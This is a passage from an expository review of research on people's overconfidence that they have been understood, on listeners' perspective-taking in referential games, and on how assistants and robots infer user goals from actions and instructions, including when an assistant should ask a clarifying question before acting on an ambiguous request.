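Speakers thought that listeners had understood 72% of the time. According to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, listeners in fact misunderstood 39% of the time, so they understood 61%. Four out of five speakers overestimated their success, as Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) note in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*

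The newspaper also reported that when speakers thought they had succeeded, they were wrong 46% of the time. So did Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a story from the university's news office. That can't be right if the other figures are. The numbers fit together only if the 46% is a share of the misunderstandings. Of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, speakers thought 46% had come across, and of those that listeners understood, speakers thought 12% had failed:

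0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61% ≈ 72%

Out of every 100 sentences, then, speakers missed about 18 misunderstandings and imagined about 7 that hadn't happened. A speaker who believed the listener had understood was wrong about a quarter of the time, which is lower than nearly half. But most of the errors were still overestimates of how well the speaker had been understood. Keysar, in *Communication and miscommunication*, treats this as a sign that misunderstandings have a systematic cause and aren't just random.

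Speakers overestimated how well they were understood more for ambiguous structures than for ambiguous words. Henly suggested that speakers realized they couldn't use tone of voice to distinguish a letter in the mail from a letter of the alphabet. In the sentence about Angela and the gun, they could at least pause in a suitable place, and they apparently overestimated how much the pause helped.

### People who knew the meaning but hadn't spoken

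One explanation for the illusion is the "curse of knowledge", which makes it hard for people who know something to imagine not knowing it. Keysar and Henly tested this by telling another 37 people what each speaker meant and playing them the recordings. These overhearers judged that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the actual 61%.

The overhearers knew as much about the intended meaning as the speakers did, so if that knowledge alone made a sentence seem clear, they should have overestimated too. Keysar concluded that speaking itself must contribute. He suggested that speaking takes up attention people need to judge their own clarity. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they used as clues, and may think these are easier to hear than they are. He compared this to people who keep a lottery ticket because they chose the numbers, even when someone offers to swap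 it for one with better odds.

Knowing the intended meaning may still be necessary for the illusion, even though it isn't sufficient. A speaker pauses after "man" because of that meaning, and may hear the pause as more obvious for the same reason. The overhearers also weren't judging their own success, which could make anyone's estimates more cautious.

In *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness*, Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010) had speakers read ambiguous sentences either to a listener or alone. The speakers overestimated how clear they had been only when they had a listener. Keysar's explanations don't predict this difference, because a speaker who is alone still has to make the effort of speaking and still knows where the pauses are. Fay and colleagues concluded that the illusion has a social cause. Perhaps having somebody there who is trying to understand makes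 success seem likely.

### Sarcasm by email

Email is a useful test because the writer can't see or hear the recipient, and it is the closest of these cases to a typed request. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005), people sent a partner sincere and sarcastic statements, either by email or as voice recordings. Senders expected their partners to recognize the tone about 78% of the time. Partners who heard a recording were right roughly three in four times. Those who read an email were right only about 56% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

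The senders seem to have overlooked how much their voices contributed to the meaning. Someone writing a sarcastic sentence hears it in a sarcastic tone, so the sarcasm seems to be in the words. The illusion therefore doesn't require a listener in the same room, although Fay and colleagues could reply that the senders still had somebody in mind.

Recipients were overconfident too, and thought they could detect sarcasm equally well in both forms. The curse of knowledge can't explain their overconfidence, because they didn't know what the sender meant.

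People asking an assistant for help are rarely sarcastic, so the 56% figure is little evidence of how often requests fail. But the same mechanism could well apply when a request leaves out facts. A user who types "fix the totals" may feel that the words identify one particular spreadsheet, just as someone writing a sarcastic sentence feels that it sounds sarcastic.

### Friends, couples and strangers

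In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) found that people judge their own clarity less accurately with someone they know well than with strangers. In their second and third experiments, two couples sat in a circle facing outward. One person said ten ambiguous phrases, trying to convey the one of four possible meanings that the experimenters had assigned to each. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express interest in how somebody was, annoyance that they were late, suspicion of an affair, or a playful guess that they were planning a surprise party. The speaker's partner and both strangers each chose a meaning for every phrase, and the speaker then guessed how many phrases each of them had understood.

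All three listeners heard the same words in the same voice, so speakers couldn't have been clearer with one than with another. In the first group, 60 college students in close mixed-sex pairs, speakers expected their partners to do much better than the strangers, but the partners did only marginally better. The second group was 24 couples who had been married for an average of 14.4 years. Savitsky and colleagues detected no advantage for spouses over strangers, although husbands and wives were more confident about each other, both as speakers and as listeners. On a scale from 0 to 10, speakers rated their confidence at 6.27 for a spouse and 5.00 for a stranger.

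In the game, though, spouses could use little of what they knew about each other. A husband may have learned over 14 years that "It's getting hot in here" means he should open a window, but that doesn't help him if the experimenters pick the meaning at random. He has to rely on his wife's voice, like any other listener. Speakers may have applied a rule that works at home ("he usually knows what I mean") without noticing that it didn't apply in the game. Savitsky and colleagues make a related point about chefs and their deputies, who may understand each other very well in the kitchen and then wrongly expect to do so elsewhere.

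Savitsky and colleagues' first experiment suggests that people also make less effort with friends. A director told a listener to move objects around a grid, some of which only the listener could see. For example, the director might ask for "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse they could both see, when the listener could also see a toy mouse hidden from the director. Listeners glanced at the hidden object about as often with a friend as with a stranger (63% and 65% of the time). But with a friend they took longer to look away from it, and they picked it up in 24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues think everyone starts from their own view and corrects it, but that people "let down their guard" with friends, whom they expect to see things as they do.

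### Two people who are both sure

Most of these experiments concentrate on one side's overconfidence. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) measured it on both sides in 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most in Beijing. The pairs sat back to back. For each of 12 ambiguous phrases, the speaker tried to convey one of four meanings by voice alone. The listener picked a meaning and said whether the choice was correct, and the speaker said whether the listener had understood. The researchers offered both sides incentives for success.

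Speakers also guessed whether someone who knew no Chinese would work out the right meaning from a recording. Lau and colleagues then played the recordings to 120 Americans who didn't know the language.

| Listener | Chose the right meaning | Speaker's estimate | Listener's own estimate | Wrong when both thought it had worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandarin speaker | 44% | 70% | 85% | 48% |
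| American with no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% | 58% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so the voices carried some information, even to the Americans. But Mandarin-speaking listeners thought they had understood almost twice as many phrases as they had, and they overestimated more than the speakers did.

The American result sounds stranger than it is. These listeners had an English version of each phrase and its four meanings in front of them, so an estimate of 65% doesn't mean that they thought they understood Chinese. They thought they could read a stranger's tone. Their speakers allowed for the missing language, cutting their estimates by 20 percentage points when real accuracy was only 9 points lower. That still left them too optimistic, and about people who weren't in the room, which is another difficulty for the idea that overestimation needs a listener present. (Each speaker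 did have a Mandarin-speaking listener sitting behind them at the time.)

People were overconfident, and their confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy, so it was a poor guide to which phrases they should check. Lau and colleagues had people rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and correlated the ratings with accuracy across each person's 12 phrases. The average correlation was 0.17 for Mandarin-speaking listeners and 0.23 for speakers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When the listeners were American, the averages fell to 0.15 for them and 0.09 for speakers. Keysar and Henly had already found that listeners were just as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood.

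Even when speaker and listener both thought a phrase had come across, their agreement was weak evidence that it had. They agreed on this 61% of the time, and they were both wrong in 48% of those cases. We should expect about this much overlap in errors from two people who each say yes most of the time without knowing much, since 85% of 70% is 60%, though Lau and colleagues call it strikingly high. It is more worrying that learning both people were satisfied would reduce the chance of a misunderstanding by only 8 percentage points, from 56% overall to 48%.

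### Recognizing the words

Ren and colleagues tested whether knowing part of a language gives people a better sense of what they are missing. They randomly assigned 116 Italians and 296 native Mandarin speakers to hear 12 ambiguous phrases in either Spanish, which is close to Italian, or the Northern Jiangsu dialect of Chinese, which is closer to Mandarin. None of them knew either language. Everyone saw a translation before choosing which of four meanings the speaker intended. A separate group of native Spanish speakers heard the Spanish recordings.

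| Listeners | Recording | Chose the right meaning | Thought they were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |
| Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% |

Italians understood more of the Spanish speakers' intentions than the Chinese speakers', but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. They overestimated their understanding by 40 points for Spanish and 28 for Chinese. Mandarin speakers were no better at identifying intentions in the Chinese dialect than in Spanish, but thought they were. Recognizing words seems to make people feel they know what the speaker intended. In these experiments, though, everyone was given a translation of the sentence, so only the speaker's intention was in doubt.

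Ren and colleagues assigned the recordings at random, so these two comparisons are solid. Their broader conclusion, that the illusion keeps growing as a language gets closer to one's own, is less secure. It relies on comparing the Spanish listeners, who overestimated by 48 points, with the Italians, and groups evidently differ in how readily they say they are right. The Mandarin speakers overestimated by 45 points for Spanish, a language unrelated to theirs, which is more than the Italians did for a related one.

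Ren and colleagues also report that confidence statistically explains the effect of closeness. This is unsurprising, because listeners rated their confidence immediately after saying whether they were right, and the two questions are nearly the same.

### Ambiguity by design

These percentages don't measure how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary life. The experimenters chose ambiguous phrases and assigned the meanings at random, so each meaning was equally likely beforehand and the listener had only the speaker's voice to go on. Outside the laboratory, someone who arrives half an hour late and hears "What have you been up to?" can make a good guess at the meaning from the situation.

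The size of the illusion also depends on difficulty. Ren and colleagues point out that people generally overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. A listener who is right 42% of the time has more room to overestimate their accuracy than to underestimate it. If most everyday remarks are easy to understand, people could on average overestimate their success only slightly, or even underestimate it, and the illusion would matter mainly for the minority of remarks that are unclear.

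Keysar and Henly acknowledged that people might avoid such ambiguous sentences when composing their own rather than reading out somebody else's. They thought this unlikely, and the speakers who called a flying bat just "a bat" give them some support. Keysar added that the experiment made speakers more careful than usual by warning them that every sentence was ambiguous. In everyday speech, people get no warning and may not notice a second meaning. This is a good reason to expect overconfidence about ambiguous remarks outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how common those remarks are.

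The studies are also closely related, which is some reason for caution. Keysar took part in most of them, and both Lau and colleagues and Ren and colleagues adapted their phrases from Savitsky and colleagues. The work by Newton and by Kruger and colleagues matters partly because they found a similar illusion with quite different material.

### When the listener can answer

Listeners in these games couldn't ask what the speaker meant, whereas matchers in the Tangram task relied on such questions. Lau and colleagues accept that their results apply directly only to one-way messages, such as emails, texts, voicemails and lectures. In conversation, people can read each other's faces and gestures and correct each other, so they may discover a misunderstanding before it does harm.

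But Lau and colleagues think the problem can occur in conversation too. They note that researchers who study how people take turns and repair misunderstandings have rarely measured whether people understand each other correctly after a repair. Other experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when a conversation stops making sense. Lau and colleagues also cite a study of hospital doctors, who could ask as many questions as they liked.

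Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed pairs of first-year doctors at a Chicago children's hospital after one had handed over patients to the other. The outgoing doctor predicted what the incoming doctor would list as the most important information about each patient, and the incoming doctor then made the list. For 60% of the 72 patients, the outgoing doctor had failed to convey the item they considered most important but believed they had conveyed it. The two also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Both still rated the handoffs highly. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the conditions were good because the doctors met in a dedicated room and more experienced doctors supervised them.

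Ren and colleagues summarize this as a loss of about 60% of the information, which overstates the result. Chang and colleagues would have counted a failure even if the incoming doctor had heard and remembered an item but not ranked it among the most important. Still, a doctor who doesn't know what a colleague considers most urgent may make a bad decision at night. Keysar told the hospital that miscommunication was worse when the stakes were high, but the study had no low-stakes handoffs to compare. It does show that high stakes and the chance to ask questions weren't enough to prevent the problem.

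Doctors successfully passed on 65% of tasks to be done and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of plain facts about the patient. Perhaps listeners can tell why a task matters without being told, whereas the speaker has to explain why a fact matters and may leave that out because it seems obvious.

Being able to ask a question helps only if someone suspects a misunderstanding. In Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, people stop once both feel that they understand each other well enough, but in Lau and colleagues' experiment that feeling had little to do with success. Mandarin-speaking listeners misunderstood 56% of the phrases and thought they were right about most of those. We estimate from the experiment's averages that they both misunderstood and doubted about 10% of all phrases, so if they had asked whenever they were in doubt, they would have brought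 up fewer than one in five of their misunderstandings. If speakers had also checked whenever they were in doubt, the two together would have brought up about half, because neither person had any reason to question the rest.

Someone who types a request is in the speaker's position, with the added disadvantage that they can't hear or see the listener. If the request seems clear to them, they won't volunteer the missing detail, so the assistant has to start any repair, and it may not notice that information is missing.

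Even when one person tries to correct a misunderstanding, the other may misunderstand the correction. Lau and colleagues tell the story of Y. Bassok, who phoned a travel agent for a ticket. The agent wanted his surname and the initial of his first name, so he began with "Y". She apparently heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realized what had gone wrong, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled out his last name, B-A-S-S-O-K. She said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass, because she seems to have heard the last two letters as the word "OK".

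## When speakers know the listener sees something they cannot

In Savitsky and colleagues' grid game, the listener could see a toy mouse that the speaker couldn't, much as an assistant may find three spreadsheets when the user is thinking of one. In earlier experiments of the same kind, listeners had seemed surprisingly careless about the speaker's point of view.

### Reaching for the hidden candle

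In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) used an upright grid of 16 slots, some with closed backs so that only the listener could see into them. The speaker, called the director, was a confederate. In one grid, the listener saw three candles, but the smallest was in a closed slot, so a director who asked for "the small candle" could only mean the medium-sized one.

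In the first experiment, 20 listeners reached for the object the director couldn't see on 23% of trials like this one, and they usually moved it. They never reached for the hidden object when it was something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. Keysar and colleagues then had another 40 listeners put the hidden objects into the closed slots themselves, to rule out the possibility that listeners had lost track of which slots were closed. These listeners still reached for the wrong object 20% of the time.

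Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, also had listeners put the critical object in a bag, so that the sight of it couldn't distract them. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, report that 71% of listeners still tried to move it at least once in four critical trials, and that the overall error rate was 30%. Barr, in *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*, puts the overall rate at around 20%.

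These listeners plainly didn't limit their search to objects that both people could see. It is harder to tell whether they ignored the director's view at first, because the experiments compared a hidden candle with a hidden monkey. As Barr acknowledges, they also needed a small candle that the director could see. If listeners looked at the hidden candle less than at a shared one, they were already using common ground to some extent. The hidden candle also matched the words "small candle" better than the shared ones did, since it was the smallest of the three.

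### Early use of the speaker's view

*The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003) compared how listeners interpret an ambiguous instruction when the speaker can see both possible objects and when the speaker can see only one. A confederate acting as the speaker told listeners who could see two red triangles to put a shape above "the red triangle". When the speaker could also see both triangles, listeners looked at each about equally often. When one was hidden from the speaker, listeners preferred the one they could both see from the earliest moments, although the hidden one still distracted them.

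An instruction that fits two triangles is odd, though, and that might make listeners think about what the speaker can see. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, avoided this problem with instructions such as "pick up the big duck", which fitted only one object. Their 16 listeners saw a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. People usually say "big" to distinguish something from a smaller thing of the same kind, so if the speaker couldn't see the small box, "big" was a clue that the speaker meant the duck. Listeners used this clue, looking more at the big duck before the word "duck" could have affected where they looked.

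Barr argues that listeners in some of these studies narrow down the objects before anyone speaks, and then process the words without considering what the speaker can see. But Heller and colleagues found no difference between their conditions until the word "big" could have had an effect, so the objection seems weaker against their experiment.

More recently, Barr and colleagues tested listeners whose view conflicted with the speaker's. The speaker prepared a description such as "the large bone", then looked away while one picture on the screen changed. The speaker might have seen only one pair of pictures that differed in size, while the change gave the listener a second pair. "Large" was then enough to identify the bone from the speaker's view, but listeners settled on it that early only when there was a single pair from both points of view. In the second of two experiments, 32 listeners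 clicked on the right picture 99.9% of the time, but they took about a tenth of a second longer when there was a single pair from only one point of view. They evidently remembered what the speaker had seen but found it hard to use quickly.

### Sharing the effort

In *The Division of Labor in Communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021) argue that if considering another person's view takes effort, how much of it each person should do depends on how much they expect the other to do. They give the example of helping someone spot your dog in a busy park. You would probably mention the breed or the collar even if you could see only one dog, because the other person might see several. If they expect this help, they don't have to work out which dogs you can see.

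On this account, the confederates in the candle experiments broke an expectation. They and the listener both knew that some slots were closed, yet the confederates spoke as if those slots had to be empty.

Hawkins and colleagues had 83 pairs play an online game by text message. The director saw a grid of objects that varied in shape, color and texture, and described one of them for the matcher. On half of the trials, curtains hid two of the nine cells from the director but not from the matcher. When the target was, for example, the only star the director could see, "star" was enough to identify it, but directors typed an average of 1.3 more words when there were curtains. Putting a second star where both players could see it added only 0.6 words.

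These directors added the extra words to allow for something they couldn't see. The words can't be slips like the "small" in the triangle game, because the directors had no private objects to compare with the target.

The extra words turned out to be unnecessary, because the curtains never hid an object with the target's shape. Matchers chose wrongly on only 2.5% of trials, about equally often with and without curtains. The directors were taking a precaution, and how much such a precaution helps depends on the matcher. Suppose one object is behind a curtain, and it is equally likely to have any of the game's four shapes, four colors and four textures. A matcher who ignores the director's view will have to guess whenever the hidden object also fits the description. "The star" will then succeed about 88% of the time, "the blue star" 97% and "the blue checked star" 99%. If the matcher always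 rules out hidden objects, all three descriptions succeed every time, so the extra words don't help.

Hawkins and colleagues combine this with the cost of thinking about the other person. Each player puts a weight, *w*, on the other's view, as in the mixture formula that Mozuraitis and colleagues fitted to the disguised crayon, and chooses the weight that gives the highest value of:

chance that the matcher picks the right object − β × *w*

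The parameter β sets the penalty for the effort of perspective-taking. If β is zero, both players should consider the other's view completely. At a β of 0.2, the best weight to give the other's view in the simulations was 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener, and at a high enough β the best weight fell to zero. The speaker switches from "the square" to "the blue square" at 0.36, so a little more effort would increase the penalty without changing the words.

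The mixture formula could measure such a weight but did not explain its size. Here the size depends on a trade-off between effort and the chance of success. The chance of success also depends on the other player's weight, which neither player can observe, so each has to estimate it. A listener who expects detailed descriptions can save effort by choosing whatever fits the words best. This is sensible if speakers usually give enough detail, even though it sometimes leads a listener to pick up a candle that the speaker can't see.

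Keysar and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2000 that egocentric listeners should make few mistakes, because speakers tailor what they say to the listener. The main disagreement is over whether people rely on a fixed habit or adjust their effort to their partner.

### Scripted and natural directors

In their second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues repeated the 2003 study online with 116 pairs. Some directors had to send the original wording on the critical trials, such as "the tape" for a cassette when the matcher could also see a roll of sticky tape hidden from the director. Others wrote whatever they liked. The 2016 study had made the same comparison with fewer people.

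| Study | Errors with the scripted wording | Errors with natural wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keysar, Lin and Barr | 30% | Not tested |
| Hawkins and Goodman | 43% | 24% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 51% | 20% |

Independent judges rated how well each description fitted the target and the hidden object. The scripted descriptions fitted the hidden object at least as well as the target, while the directors' own fitted the target much better. The directors wrote theirs without knowing what was hidden. One wrote "the clear audio cassette tape" even though they could see only one object that anyone would call tape.

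The comparison is good evidence that listeners go wrong with ordinary speakers less often than the original experiments suggested. It is weaker evidence that listeners reason about how much effort the speaker is making. A completely egocentric matcher would also do better with "audio cassette", because those words rule out the sticky tape from the matcher's own point of view. Across the items, matchers made fewer errors the better a description fitted the target relative to the hidden object (a correlation of −0.81), which both explanations predict.

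Changes over time should help distinguish these explanations. If listeners adjust to their partner, those with scripted directors should learn that they aren't getting much help and put in more effort themselves. Errors fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. But these figures combine both groups, and Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that the two groups improved at different rates, although their account predicted that the gap would shrink. Listeners also learned of each mistake and had to try again, so they may simply have got better at the task. Samuel and Cole (2025), in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, point to some evidence that egocentric bias fades with practice at taking different viewpoints.

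The scripted condition may also have been unusually misleading. Its directors could write their own messages on many of the other trials, and these were often very specific, such as "the red over ear headphones" when there was only one pair. A matcher used to such detail had more reason than usual to take a bare "tape" at face value. This could help explain why errors were more common than in 2003, though some people may also have misunderstood the curtains on the screen.

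A terse director doesn't always cause mistakes. In a supplementary experiment with 72 people and the simple colored shapes, a computer program played the director and named only the shape, even when a hidden object had that shape too. Matchers chose wrongly on 4.9% of these trials, a lower rate than on the ordinary trials. This fits the effort account if people can easily keep track of what the director sees in a small, tidy display. In that case, the high error rates require both an unhelpful director and a demanding task. Rubio Fernandez (2017) notes that adults made virtually no errors in an early version of the task, before researchers adapted it for eye tracking.

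### What each person has to know

The first experiment made it hard for directors to miss that the matcher might see objects they couldn't. The instructions showed an example of such an object, directors had to pass a quiz about it, and the curtains stayed in view while they typed. The person with the spreadsheet has no such reminder. The experiment therefore shows that people allow for gaps they know about, which is encouraging, but it provides little evidence of how often they notice gaps on their own.

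Knowing that something is hidden doesn't tell the speaker which detail will help. Natural directors in the second experiment did worst when the target was a round hairbrush and the hidden object was a flat one. In the 2016 version, many wrote "hair brush", which was more precise than the scripted "brush" but no more useful. A director can cover nearly every possibility in three words when there are four shapes, four colors and four textures, but someone describing a task to an assistant can't list everything that might be in its files.

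The account also needs people to judge how hard the other person will try, because dividing the effort saves time only when their estimates roughly agree. In the simulations, each player begins with no idea how hard the other will try and treats every weight as equally likely, so the speaker adds some detail to be safe. But the studies of ambiguous phrases suggest that real speakers are too optimistic about whether listeners will understand. In Savitsky and colleagues' study, listeners made more mistakes with friends than with strangers, possibly because each friend left the work to the other.

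It is also unclear how people could arrive at a good estimate. Hawkins and colleagues accept that calculating the best weight from scratch every time would take more effort than it saved. They suggest that people learn suitable levels of effort over many conversations, then make small, easy changes for a particular partner. Ryskin (2020) called it an open question how speakers and listeners choose their weights. If people rely on long experience with other people, that experience may be a poor guide to a new kind of listener.

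### A user who leaves the work to the assistant

In the model, a user who believes that an assistant can work out anything from the context expects a listener with a weight of 1. Extra words then take time to type and bring no benefit, so the best choice is the shortest message that would identify the spreadsheet from the user's own point of view. Given this mistaken belief, "Fix the totals" is a sensible request.

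Overestimating the assistant looks like egocentrism from the outside, but the remedy may be different. A user who overestimates the assistant and then sees it edit the wrong spreadsheet has a reason to expect less of it and to name the file next time. If the assistant guesses wrong and nobody notices, the user will keep overestimating it. For a user who wasn't thinking about the assistant at all, learning its limits may help less, because they still have to remember those limits while they type.

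It can be reasonable to leave more of the work to an assistant. Hawkins and colleagues expect partners to divide the effort unevenly when one can do the harder part more easily, as an adult can when talking to a child. An assistant that can read a whole folder in seconds should probably do more of the searching than a person would.

But effort can only make up for missing words if the listener has enough information. The matcher in the candle game could see which slots were closed, so could always work out which candle the director meant. An assistant that can tell which spreadsheet is open on the user's screen is in much the same position. If it sees only three files and the words "fix the totals", it has no way to tell which file the user means, however carefully it considers the user's point of view.

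## An assistant that assumes its user is informative

An assistant that can't tell what a user wants from the words alone can still go by how people usually phrase requests. Suppose a user types "clean up the data folder", which contains some old raw files. Half of the users who make this request want the raw files kept, and half want them deleted.

Suppose also that informative users who want the files kept say so 95% of the time. Egocentric users who want them kept say so only 30% of the time, perhaps because they can't imagine anyone deleting raw data. Users of either type who want the files deleted always send the short request.

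Out of 1,000 users, 500 want the files kept and 500 want them deleted, and all of those who want them deleted send the short request. If all users are informative, 25 of those who want the files kept also send it, so the chance that a short request comes from someone who wants the files kept is 25 in 525, or about 5%. If all users are egocentric, 350 of those who want the files kept send it, and the chance is 350 in 850, or about 41%.

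Suppose a wrong deletion has a loss of 10 and asking a question has a loss of 1. An assistant that assumes informative users calculates an expected loss of about 0.5 for deleting the files, so it deletes them. An assistant that assumes egocentric users calculates an expected loss of about 4.1, so it asks. Both received the same words and applied Bayes' rule correctly, and differ only in their speaker model.

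Real users are presumably a mixture. Asking becomes the better choice when the chance that the files must stay exceeds 10%, which happens if more than one in nine of the users who want them kept fail to say so. If *e* is the share of egocentric users, this means

0.05 × (1 − *e*) + 0.70 × *e* > 1/9

or *e* above about 9.4%. So even if nine users in ten are informative, the assistant should ask.

### Learning goals from what people do

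Researchers first built this kind of assumption into robots that watched people. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers what someone wants from their behavior by assuming that they pursue it efficiently, as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that efficient behavior can teach a robot poorly, since someone who makes coffee quickly doesn't show it where the spare coffee is.

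"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though teaching isn't a separate goal.

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make staples and paperclips. The person goes first and makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but gets the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that expects this kind of teaching can also infer from two staples that the person's preference for staples is fairly strong, since otherwise they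 would have made one of each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a person steering a robot around a map so that the robot could learn which places were valuable. In an efficient demonstration, the person steered straight to the best place and stayed there, while in an instructive one they also visited other good places. The robot learned more from instructive demonstrations, even though it used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for both kinds. It also did best when its model of the person assumed some unreliability. If the model assumes random behavior, the robot learns nothing from what it observes, and if the model assumes perfect behavior, the robot can't separate the many goals that would lead to the same path.

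These gains came from simulated people who taught well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their best pair of strategies requires the human and the robot to coordinate in advance, which they called infeasible in reality.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced perfect coordination with a psychological model of teaching. The simulated human is pedagogic, which means they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn, but they make some mistakes. The robot is pragmatic, which means it expects to be taught and interprets the human's actions accordingly.

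In the paper's example, the human wants soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad. On the second turn, the human waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that the human wants soup. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't reach that conclusion from the same actions. The pragmatic robot inferred it from an omission, much as Grice's reader did from the reference letter. But if the human had waited because the phone rang, the inference would have had no basis.

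With four possible recipes, the simulated pairs cooked the right one this often:

| How reliably the human chooses well | Standard robot, human who ignores what it learns | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly well (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Well (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The parameter β plays the same role as α in the speaker rule. The advantage is large when the human chooses well and small when the human is erratic. But both the human and the robot change between the columns. Fisac and colleagues didn't report how a pragmatic robot performs with a human who isn't trying to teach it, the combination that matters most for egocentric users.

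### Learning goals from instructions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended goal inference to spoken instructions. Its system, CLIPS, assumes that a person plans what both partners should do, then mentions a few important steps from the plan. For each possible goal, CLIPS estimates how likely the person would have been to act and speak as they did, using a language model to judge the wording. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across those goals.

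In one household task, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant, CLIPS, has to work out that this means three of each. In a puzzle with locked doors, a person asks for a red key but needs two keys to reach the gem they want, and CLIPS fetches both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with a literal listener, which interpreted the instruction without considering the person's actions or goals. Plans made with the literal listener were about one and a half times as long. In the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 74% on average, compared with 55% for a version that used only the instruction.

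CLIPS infers less from omissions than the robot in the kitchen did. It assumes that people mention a random selection of the important steps, so leaving out the second key is little evidence that the person doesn't need it. An assistant can therefore assume that what people say is relevant without assuming that it is complete.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made CLIPS learn only from what the person does and says. Otherwise, an assistant that has done nothing so far might take its own inactivity as part of the person's plan and conclude that the person doesn't need help. The researchers designed the test problems themselves, including the instructions, so the results show what is possible when people speak roughly as the model predicts. CLIPS also couldn't ask questions.

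Later systems are larger and make fewer assumptions about people. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft. It had to infer the design from the blocks a player placed or removed, with more than 10^400 designs possible. Earlier work had considered fewer than 20 goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of how people play. The two that assumed players choose nearly the best action predicted real players badly. They finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded games gave better results. Players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Replacing the assumption of near-optimal play with data is a clear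 improvement, though the recordings came from only five people, and the assistant learned from what players did with blocks rather than from what they said.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps a person cook and infers the intended dish from their actions, their words and their answers to its questions. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the dish outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. In 967 simulated sessions, it made an average of 4.9 mistakes per session without questions. With about two questions per session, it averaged between 3.1 and 4.1 mistakes, depending on its language model.

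*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to assistants that run on language models. In its system, REVOIR, a language model lists things the user might want and rates how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

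Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that controlled the simulated users, so its success didn't depend on knowing them exactly. But the simulated users were language models, which may leave out different things than people do. REVOIR's speaker model is also harder to find than the one in the data-folder example, because nobody specifies how often users fail to mention a wish, and that expectation is implicit in the language model's ratings.

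### Which mistake costs more

In the data-folder example, an assistant can assume that its user is more informative than they are, or less. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the same choice for robots that learn from demonstrations. A literal human pursues a goal without trying to teach it, and a literal robot assumes the human is doing this. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will help a literal robot learn the goal, and a pedagogic robot, like the pragmatic one in the kitchen, assumes the human is teaching it.

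In their example, a robot watches someone to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine, and it starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to choose either, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show this. If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot puts the chance that the grass is forbidden at two in three, while a pedagogic robot is certain that it is. The pedagogic robot is far too confident if the person chose the pavement for no particular reason.

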